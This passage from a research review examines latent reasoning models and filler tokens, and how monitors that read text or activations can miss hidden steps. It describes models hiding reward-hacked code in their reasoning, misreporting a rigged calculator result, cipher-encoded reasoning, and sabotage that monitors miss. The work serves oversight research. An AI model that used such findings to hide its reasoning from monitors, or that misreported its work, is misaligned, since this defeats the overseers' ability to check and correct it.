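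They also checked whether the first vector matched the first written step, the second vector the second step, and so on. Agreement fell sharply after the early steps in every model, which they take as evidence that the vectors are not an ordered scratchpad. The test may be too strict, because Coconut's training gives each step two vectors. A model that stored its first two results in the third and fifth vectors would fail even if its steps were in order. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński and colleagues found this arrangement in a CODI model on three-step problems and used activation patching to confirm that the model relied on the stored results. This is the most direct evidence that a latent reasoning model stores its steps at different positions in the sequence and uses them.

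The controls cast more doubt on another claim, that hidden vectors do something text can't. Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. Given a list of facts such as "every yerpus is a yimpus", the model has to find a chain linking a named individual to a category. The researchers made the model continue in words after one or two vectors and measured how likely it was to name each category next. In one puzzle, the most likely category after one vector had a probability of 0.33. After two vectors, a category on a different branch had a probability of 0.87. They concluded that the model uses the vectors to explore several paths at once, as in a breadth-first search, before settling on one.

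Searching several paths in parallel would make the hidden steps less like text, which has to name one path at a time. But Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern with the fixed tokens. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the hidden reasoning short on ProsQA and on PrOntoQA, an easier set of category puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer even with no vectors. The models probably find the answer while reading the question, so they have nothing left to search for in the hidden steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues that found parallel search in models trained from scratch, but not in pretrained models that learned latent reasoning later.

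### Removing the vectors

On arithmetic, the vectors do affect the answer. Aswal and colleagues compared accuracy with and without them:

| GPT-2 model | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% → 7.7% | 98.0% → 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% → 25.6% | 80.0% → 80.0% |
| Fixed tokens with Coconut's stages | 26.4% → 21.4% | 95.4% → 95.6% |
| Coconut with its stages mixed | 30.8% → 39.1% | 96.0% → 91.8% |

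The size of these changes is hard to interpret because removing the vectors also puts a model in a situation it may not have been trained for. Coconut's 7.7 per cent is below the 16.5 per cent that Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. The last model got better at arithmetic without the vectors, nearly matching the 41.9 per cent of a model that writes its steps. Its training had mixed examples from different stages, so it probably went back to writing solutions.

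A separate test avoids this problem. Aswal and colleagues ran Coconut and CODI on one question and replaced the activations at the vector positions with those from another question. This moved the output strongly towards the second question's answer on arithmetic, but had almost no effect on ProsQA.

A model can depend on its vectors without being any better for them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer at once, after hidden vectors or after written steps, depending on a marker in the prompt. All three modes therefore shared the same weights and training examples. These are the differences on GSM8K, in percentage points:

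| Model | Gain of hidden vectors over answering at once | Gain of written steps over hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 | 19.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.9 | 29.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | −2.4 | 19.9 |

Most of the advantage that latent reasoning models have over models trained only on answers seems to come from learning the written solutions. Except perhaps for CODI on GPT-2, these models gain little from the extra serial depth available to them. But training one network in three modes may weaken its performance in each, so these results don't prove that a model specialising in hidden vectors would gain as little.

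### Changing what the vectors hold

Three studies of larger models found that the contents of the vectors mattered much less. Chang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and other benchmarks. Removing every vector changed 10.7 per cent of answers. Transplanting vectors from another problem changed 2.5 per cent, while transplanting written steps changed 95 per cent. They describe the vector transplants as an effective transfer of reasoning plans, because 48.3 per cent of them shifted the model in the donor problem's direction. If this means that the donor problem's answer became more likely, we would expect about half to do so by chance. Nudging a vector in whatever direction made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1 per cent of answers. This shows that the vectors can influence the answer, but it is little evidence of what they normally contribute.

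Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from similar results. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, they trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to use five Coconut vectors on PrOntoQA, then swapped vectors between questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test:

| Model | Accuracy after swapping written steps | Accuracy after swapping hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
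| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

They call the vectors placeholders. That seems fair for this experiment, but its tasks hardly required them. The models had learned to use the vectors on puzzles that other models solve without them, and MMLU mostly tests recall. The comparison with text is also uneven, because written steps from another question often state that question's answer, which the model can copy.

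In separate tests, Zhang and colleagues skewed which options were correct, or added a passage of related information before a question. The Coconut models relied heavily on these cues. A model that relies on such cues can answer without intermediate steps, which could help explain why its vectors matter so little.

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves and explain them in five written sections. Four hidden vectors then replaced the first two sections. Kshirsagar changed the vectors both before and after a further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded legal and strong moves:

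| What filled the four positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of normal size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The reinforcement learning helped whatever the positions held, so Kshirsagar reasonably concludes that the gain is in the weights rather than in better use of the vectors. The collapse with zeros probably happened because the model had never seen input like that. But the other three sections of the explanation were still in words, so this model had a written chain of thought to work from. It also chose the same move as a chess engine only about 10 per cent of the time, close to the rate Kshirsagar would expect from random legal moves, so there may have been little reasoning about the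 board to find in any format.

### Where the studies conflict

The MMLU and chess results don't contradict the arithmetic ones, because the model could do the MMLU and chess tasks without hidden steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe largely agree with Aswal and colleagues about what the vectors contain. Both groups can read intermediate results from the vectors on arithmetic, and both find the vectors unnecessary on ProsQA. They disagree about how much one can infer about the mechanism from a readable result, and the controls support the more cautious view.

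Aswal and colleagues and Chang and colleagues report conflicting results on GSM8K. When Aswal and colleagues removed Coconut's vectors, accuracy fell by 28 points, so at least 28 per cent of answers must have changed. Chang and colleagues report that 10.7 per cent changed. Transplanting vectors also had a strong effect in one study and almost none in the other. Model size is the most likely reason. GPT-2 small can't do much of this arithmetic in its 12 layers, while a model with 8 billion parameters may solve many of the problems directly and rely little on the vectors. To test this, researchers could run the same transplants on models of several sizes and separate the problems each model can solve without the vectors from those it can't.

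For small models on short arithmetic problems, the hidden vectors resemble written steps in content and, to a large extent, in order and placement. They only partly resemble them in format, because the results appear without the operations. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-2 trained to write only the numbers CODI's vectors seemed to contain scored 34.0 per cent, compared with CODI's 43.7. The vectors may carry more than the numbers we can read, although CODI had also trained on full solutions, which could explain some of the gap.

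### Removed steps, memory blocks and loops

A model can also learn from written steps without feeding its hidden vectors back in as input. In a method that Deng and colleagues published in 2024, training gradually removes the written solution, starting from the beginning, until only the answer remains. Any step the model still computes must then happen in a later layer than the steps it depends on. GPT-2 reached 30.0 per cent on GSM8K this way. The method can be fragile, and accuracy was only 3.2 per cent when Shen and colleagues tried it on solutions written in full sentences instead of equations. Ramji and colleagues had better results with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 88.6 per cent on competition mathematics after this training, compared with 89.8 per cent after training with written steps. However, its outputs still averaged 169 tokens, which is long enough to include some written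 working. Huang and colleagues' model, described earlier, shows one way a model trained like this can arrange its computation.

Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) keep the extra positions but fill them with fixed tokens, in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*. Their model reads the question and several identical "memory blocks" in one pass. It first learns to predict the next written step after each block, and then to predict the final answer after each one. On GSM8K, it did better than Coconut at every size:

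| Model | Answering at once | Coconut | Memory blocks | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 31.1% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 36.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

These blocks are a trained form of filler and add no serial depth. Coconut's 10-point lead over pause tokens may therefore reflect the difficulty of training pause tokens more than any need for a longer chain. The first round of training gives each step its own block, which encourages the model to spread the steps along the text. The second round may undo this layout, because after it the smaller Llama model was about equally accurate whether it answered after a few blocks or many. That could happen if each block held a version of the whole solution. Aichberger and Hochreiter show that the activations differ between blocks and between questions, but they didn't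 look for individual steps, so the layout remains unknown.

Ramji and colleagues use reserved tokens in place of words, and the order of these tokens matters somewhat. Shuffling them lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 90.6 to 82.8 per cent, while shuffling the parts of a written solution lowered it from 92.6 to 81.6 per cent. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent in both cases, so the experiment does not show that each token depends on the one before.

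A looped model would carry out any extra steps in successive loops instead of at successive positions in the text. The few attempts to decode these models have not found such steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, who adapted the logit lens to a looped model and found evidence against both a step-by-step derivation and a gradual refinement of the answer. The readouts also became less meaningful as the number of loops grew, so the model may have computed intermediate values in a form that the lens couldn't detect.

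## What the difference means for monitoring

AI developers often use automated monitors to check a model's behaviour. A text monitor reads what the model writes, and an activation monitor reads its internal activations. Hidden computation may cause trouble for both, and the argument for this has two premises:

1. Some monitors expect reasoning to consist of separate steps in reading order.
2. Hidden computation doesn't have to be laid out that way.

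If both premises are true, such monitors can miss or misreport hidden steps. We call the expectation in the first premise the syntax assumption because it treats activations as if they had the word order of a sentence.

The evidence for the second premise is fairly good for filler. In DeepSeek V3, the steps of the equations appeared in order of depth on average, with no visible order from left to right. It is weaker for latent reasoning models, whose hidden vectors partly follow the order of written steps. The syntax assumption itself applies to only some monitors:

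| Method | What it reads | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | Written tokens | The model writes the relevant steps in a form that a reader can follow |
| Position-by-position decoder | One layer at every position | Each position holds part of a word, and the words form sentences from left to right |
| Activation-to-text tool | One layer at one position | Sentences can describe what the activation contains |
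| Probe | Usually one layer at chosen positions | A property chosen in advance has its own direction in the activations |
| Order-free readout | Many layers and positions | Important values have their own tokens and appear in many places |

### Text with nothing in it

A text monitor can't detect the steps that a model computes over a row of dots, however those steps are arranged. Even if the activations at the dots held a perfect derivation from left to right, the text would contain only dots. The arrangement matters only to methods that read activations.

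*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring written reasoning can fail. The text may lack the information the monitor needs, it may contain that information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. Filler is an extreme example of missing information.

Their measure of how informative the text is makes this precise. For one prompt, they sample $n$ chains of thought $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output. They then score each output $o_i$ by how much more likely it is after its own chain than after the sampled chains on average:

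$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives to output $o_i$ after chain $z_k$, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the score is $\log(0.8/0.35) \approx 0.83$. If all four chains are the same row of 25 dots, the four probabilities are equal and the score is zero.

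Anwar and colleagues used this score as a training reward to make written reasoning more informative. In one experiment, they started with a model that often wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but failed others, while its reasoning concealed the problem. After the training, a text monitor caught 37.4 per cent of these programs, up from 1.4 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. The monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of such programs from a model that was rewarded for writing more and whose reasoning was about as long.

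This is a promising way to repair written reasoning, but it can't add information to dots an experimenter fixed in advance. A high score also doesn't show that the written steps produced the answer, because reasoning that a model writes after reaching an answer can still help a monitor predict that answer.

### A cipher that keeps its word order

The syntax assumption is correct when a model writes its steps in a simple code. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The model still gave its final answers in English. Fang and Marks then tried to recover the reasoning from the model's activations without using the key.

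The 50 test questions each required two intermediate facts. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72 per cent correctly. While it wrote a word in code, the logit lens often showed the English word, most reliably around layer 58 of 80.

The decoder takes the top-ranked token at each position in that layer and drops repeated words. A small language model rewrites the result in readable English, and a larger one grades how closely it matches the real reasoning. Keeping only the lens's high-confidence tokens improved the grades considerably. On a question about the president in 1905, the text before the small model rewrote it included "find out where Roosevelt was born many was born New York City state".

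This works because ROT-13 changes the letters but not the order of the words. Each decoded word comes from the position where the model was writing it, so reading the decoded words from left to right recovers the sentence. Coded words also split into more tokens than English words, which probably explains why dropping repeats helps.

The method may not work on codes that models develop themselves. Fang and Marks trained their model on encrypted versions of its own English reasoning. They used a light form of fine-tuning, which may have left English largely intact in the middle layers. They note that a code arising from reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not map easily onto English.

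### The same decoder on a row of dots

In the earlier example, the values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. If every dot holds 79 at one layer and 158 at a deeper one, this decoder would read "79 79 79 79" at the shallower layer and report "79" after dropping the repeats. At the deeper layer, it would report "158". In either case, it would find one of the five steps.

The language model that tidies the text could then turn a missing step into a false report. Fang and Marks tell it that the transcript is corrupted and ask it to reconstruct the original paragraph. If the transcript contains only "79", the model will be inventing any derivation it writes.

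The decoder would probably do better on sums of two atomic numbers, because DeepSeek V3 holds the two facts at different positions but almost the same depth. For tungsten and carbon, the decoder might return "74 6" from layer 50, but it would miss the sum, which is most readable at the answer position nine layers later. A reader might also assume that the model retrieved 74 first, although neither fact depends on the other.

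These are predictions from the published readings of DeepSeek V3. Researchers could test them by running the unchanged decoder over the model's dots, one layer at a time, and checking whether it returns different steps at different layers.

If they do, the decoder could read across layers instead, combining the readings from all the dots at each layer and listing the values from the shallowest layer to the deepest. Ideally, this would return 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. In practice, some values would be missing, because the lens often fails to detect the starting value and the first product. The steps could also be in the wrong order, because a value can become readable some layers after the model computes it. For a latent reasoning model, it again makes sense to try reading left to right first.

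### Descriptions in full sentences

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to do this. One, the verbaliser, receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

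$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructed activations account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals.

The tool doesn't need the model's steps to be in reading order, because it describes each position separately. The order of the points within a description also matters little, since shuffling them made the reconstruction only slightly worse, as did translating the description into French. A monitor therefore shouldn't assume that the first sentence of a description is the model's first step.

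Sentences can express relations that a list of tokens can't. In one experiment, the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations included the link between even numbers and the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at one token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change did. The descriptions had apparently captured a relation that influenced the answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

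The same tool helped reveal a hidden calculation. Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator on a problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate method that traces causes inside the network supported this.

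The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. That is plausible, but it partly relies on the syntax assumption, that a plan would appear at an earlier token in the one layer the tool reads. The model could have represented the decision at that earlier token in other layers.

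A tool that reads only one layer is seriously limited when a model carries out its steps in successive layers. The tools for three Claude models read a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. In the chained sum described earlier, the first intermediate value did not reach the top of the lens's rankings in Opus 4.5 until about 71 per cent of the way through. If Opus 4.6 works similarly, the tool would read its activations before any of the values had become prominent.

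The choice of layer clearly mattered when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. A tool that read a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned this motive, while one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the motive.

The fluency of the descriptions is not evidence that the activation is organised like a sentence, because the verbaliser learns from summaries written by another Claude model before its main training and keeps their style. Its descriptions also contain made-up details, such as a historical source that does not appear in the text. Its claims are more reliable when they concern general themes or recur at neighbouring positions. In principle, the verbaliser could also make inferences of its own. If it detected 79 and "doubled", it might output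 158 before the model had computed it.

The tool can also miss suspicion that the model writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found such signs in more than 5 per cent of responses, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. On another evaluation, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the tool detected it. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but even the tokens next to the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

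Activation oracles are models that answer questions about an activation. A question can introduce structure that the activation doesn't have. For example, "What did the model do second?" assumes that there was a second step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. The oracles also made up confident answers, which were harder to spot because they fitted the question. The oracles' simple training probably made both problems worse.

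### Values without an order

The decoder that Brauer and colleagues used to recover hidden values doesn't rely on reading order at all. It has four stages:

1. Run the model on a problem with filler, and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to each of these cells in the second half of the network. Subtract each token's average probability in the same cell across many problems, and keep the 30 tokens with the highest scores.
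3. Add up each token's scores over all the cells, and keep the top 50.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what numbers or concepts the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

The subtraction in stage 2 removes tokens that appear whatever the problem is. For a token $t$ in problem $e$, the total score is roughly

$$S_e(t) = \sum_{l,p}\Big[P_e(t \mid l,p) - \overline{P}(t \mid l,p)\Big]$$

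where $P_e(t \mid l,p)$ is the probability that the lens gives the token at layer $l$ and position $p$, and $\overline{P}$ is the average over problems. As noted earlier, adding up the scores discards layer and position, so the layout of the values makes no difference.

The table shows how often the decoder recovered the hidden value on problems that the model had solved. A value counted as recovered if it was among the top two numbers or words in the list or, when a judge was used, among the judge's top two guesses. For sums of two facts, both facts had to appear.

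| Task | Model | Without a judge | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

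A judge could score well by guessing values that are common in such tasks. To test for this, Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the list from a different problem of the same kind. It then named the right values less than 2 per cent of the time, so its success depended on the contents of the list.

Two further controls tested which parts of the list it used on sums of two facts:

| What the judge received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
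|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Only the numbers in the list | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| The full list, with random numbers in place of the two facts | 39.2% | 28.2% |

Without the words, the judge did no better than taking the top two numbers. Brauer and colleagues conclude that it chooses among values in the list rather than generating them. The last row only partly supports this, because the judge still named both facts in 39 per cent of DeepSeek V3's problems after the researchers had removed them from the list. It must often have inferred them from other tokens. One list in the paper includes the Chinese word for boron and the word "Neptune", as well as the numbers 5 and 93. A judge that knows the periodic table could get both numbers from the names alone.

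The judge's knowledge of the elements helps identify which ones the model's hidden calculation involved, but it could also hide the model's mistakes. If the model had wrongly recalled neptunium's atomic number as 94, the judge might still report the correct value, 93. Results obtained with a judge are therefore better evidence of a hidden calculation's topic than of its exact values.

The judge adds almost nothing on the equations, because their nonsense names and random numbers give it no context for inferring missing values. The 82 per cent on the equations is therefore the most reliable evidence that the decoder reads values directly from the model, though it covers only the middle variable of the derivation. When another number ranked above that variable, it was usually from the same calculation. It was the next product in 67 per cent of these cases and the answer in another 14 per cent.

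The decoder needs no labels or training, but it needs a set of similar problems to calculate the averages in stage 2. Someone monitoring a single unusual conversation may not have such a set. In one test on sums of two facts, skipping the subtraction lowered the judge's accuracy from 82.4 to 73.8 per cent, so the method can still work without it. The method also requires access to all the hidden states, which outside researchers don't usually have for commercial models.

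### What a list of tokens leaves out

Even if the decoder recovers every correct value, a reader can still misinterpret the calculation. Suppose it returns 50, 79, 100, 129 and 158 for the earlier example. A reader might notice that 50 + 79 = 129 and conclude that the model added those two numbers, but the problem requires it to double 50, subtract 21, double the result and subtract 29.

Recording the layer where each value appears would help to rule out this mistake. If 100 appeared before 79, and 158 appeared between 79 and 129, a simple sum of 50 and 79 would be a poor explanation. The decoder has this information at stage 2 and discards it only when it adds up the scores, so a monitor could record each token's average layer with little extra computation.

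Relations and negation are harder to recover. A list with "delete", "backup" and "not" could come from a model that has decided not to delete a backup, or from one that has decided to delete it because the user does not need it. The list does not show what "not" applies to.

Intent has the same problem, and it may not have its own token. Brauer and colleagues suggest that a capable judge might infer a goal or an intention to deceive from related tokens. But a list with "lie" and "user" could come from a model that plans to lie to the user or from one that suspects the user of lying. An order-free readout can justify investigating, but establishing what the model was doing takes other evidence. For instance, researchers could generate descriptions at the cells where the tokens were strongest, then edit the activations there to test whether the answer depends on those activations.

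An unordered list of values works best when the hidden computation is short. Three values can come in only six orders, but five can come in 120 and ten in more than 3.6 million. Such a list is therefore better suited to the few steps that fit within a single forward pass than to a long plan.

### Detectors for latent reasoning

A latent reasoning model leaves no written steps for a text monitor to check. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes two alternatives: training probes on the hidden vectors, or turning the vectors into text with the logit lens or a specially trained decoder.

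Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested probes on a small Coconut model with six hidden vectors. Ramjee had trained the model to reason harmfully about some social situations, sometimes while still giving a harmless answer. A separate probe for each vector learned to recognise harmful reasoning from cases where it also led to harmful answers. Ramjee then tested the probes on cases where the answers were almost always harmless, whatever the reasoning:

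| Hidden vector | Accuracy on training cases | Accuracy when the answers were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% |

A probe makes no assumption about sentences, but its position can still matter a great deal. A probe on the last vector, just before the answer, would be barely better than guessing, which would score 50 per cent.

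Ramjee suggests that the model forms a harmful plan early and then suppresses it. A simpler possibility is that the probes detected traces of an extra marker, which appeared only in the prompts for harmful reasoning, in both training and testing. These traces could also fade from one vector to the next. Testing the probes on harmful reasoning that arises without a marker would help to separate the two explanations.

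Monitoring only the hidden vectors may not be enough. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results on logic puzzles suggest that a latent reasoning model may compute its answer while processing the question, so a monitor has to cover the question's token positions too.

### Whether hard tasks force models to write

A common reply to these concerns is that models still have to write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) attributes this assumption to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The assumption fits the limit on path length described earlier, because a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through tokens the model writes.

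Some experimental evidence also supports monitoring written reasoning. According to Brauer and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models struggle to evade a monitor without significant help when a task requires written reasoning. On this view, a monitor can catch a dangerous plan if the model has to write down enough of it to carry it out, even if the text leaves out other things that influenced the model.

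The argument gives more assurance against long plans than against short decisions. According to *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Arike and colleagues found in 2026 that the sabotage that monitors most often miss is simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. A model may also write out a long calculation correctly but omit the brief decision that led to it, as in the earlier example of a grade influenced by a student's name. Computation over filler can likewise serve an aim that does not appear in the text.

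A model that has to write its steps down may still write them in a form people can't read. It can get the same serial depth from a cipher, or from tokens with no meaning outside the model. The necessity argument therefore also requires that the model keep writing in ordinary language.

The argument also weakens as models become able to do more without writing. Anwar and colleagues think recent progress in this ability already casts doubt on the future of monitoring written reasoning. Parallel shortcuts can reduce the number of sequential steps a task requires, and changes to the architecture can allow a model to perform more of them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* predicts that developers will explicitly optimise future models for hidden computation, for practical reasons.

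As of November 2026, no developer had confirmed using a latent reasoning architecture in a frontier model, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). The looping reported in OpenAI's Astra would be a step toward such an architecture, though apparently a small one. The paper proposes giving qualified outsiders access to a model's architecture specifications so they can check whether the model has ways to reason other than in writing, and whether it still needs written reasoning for complex tasks.

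Anwar and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to. What it ordinarily writes may therefore be informative, but this doesn't show that the model needs to write the information down.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for direct tests of which dangerous capabilities models have without written reasoning. The filler experiments suggest that these tests should include filler of several kinds and lengths and repeated copies of the problem, as well as prompts for an immediate answer. The best result should then be the estimate of what the model can do without writing. On the equations, a test without filler would have put DeepSeek V3's accuracy at 31 per cent, about half of the 61 per cent it could reach without writing any steps.
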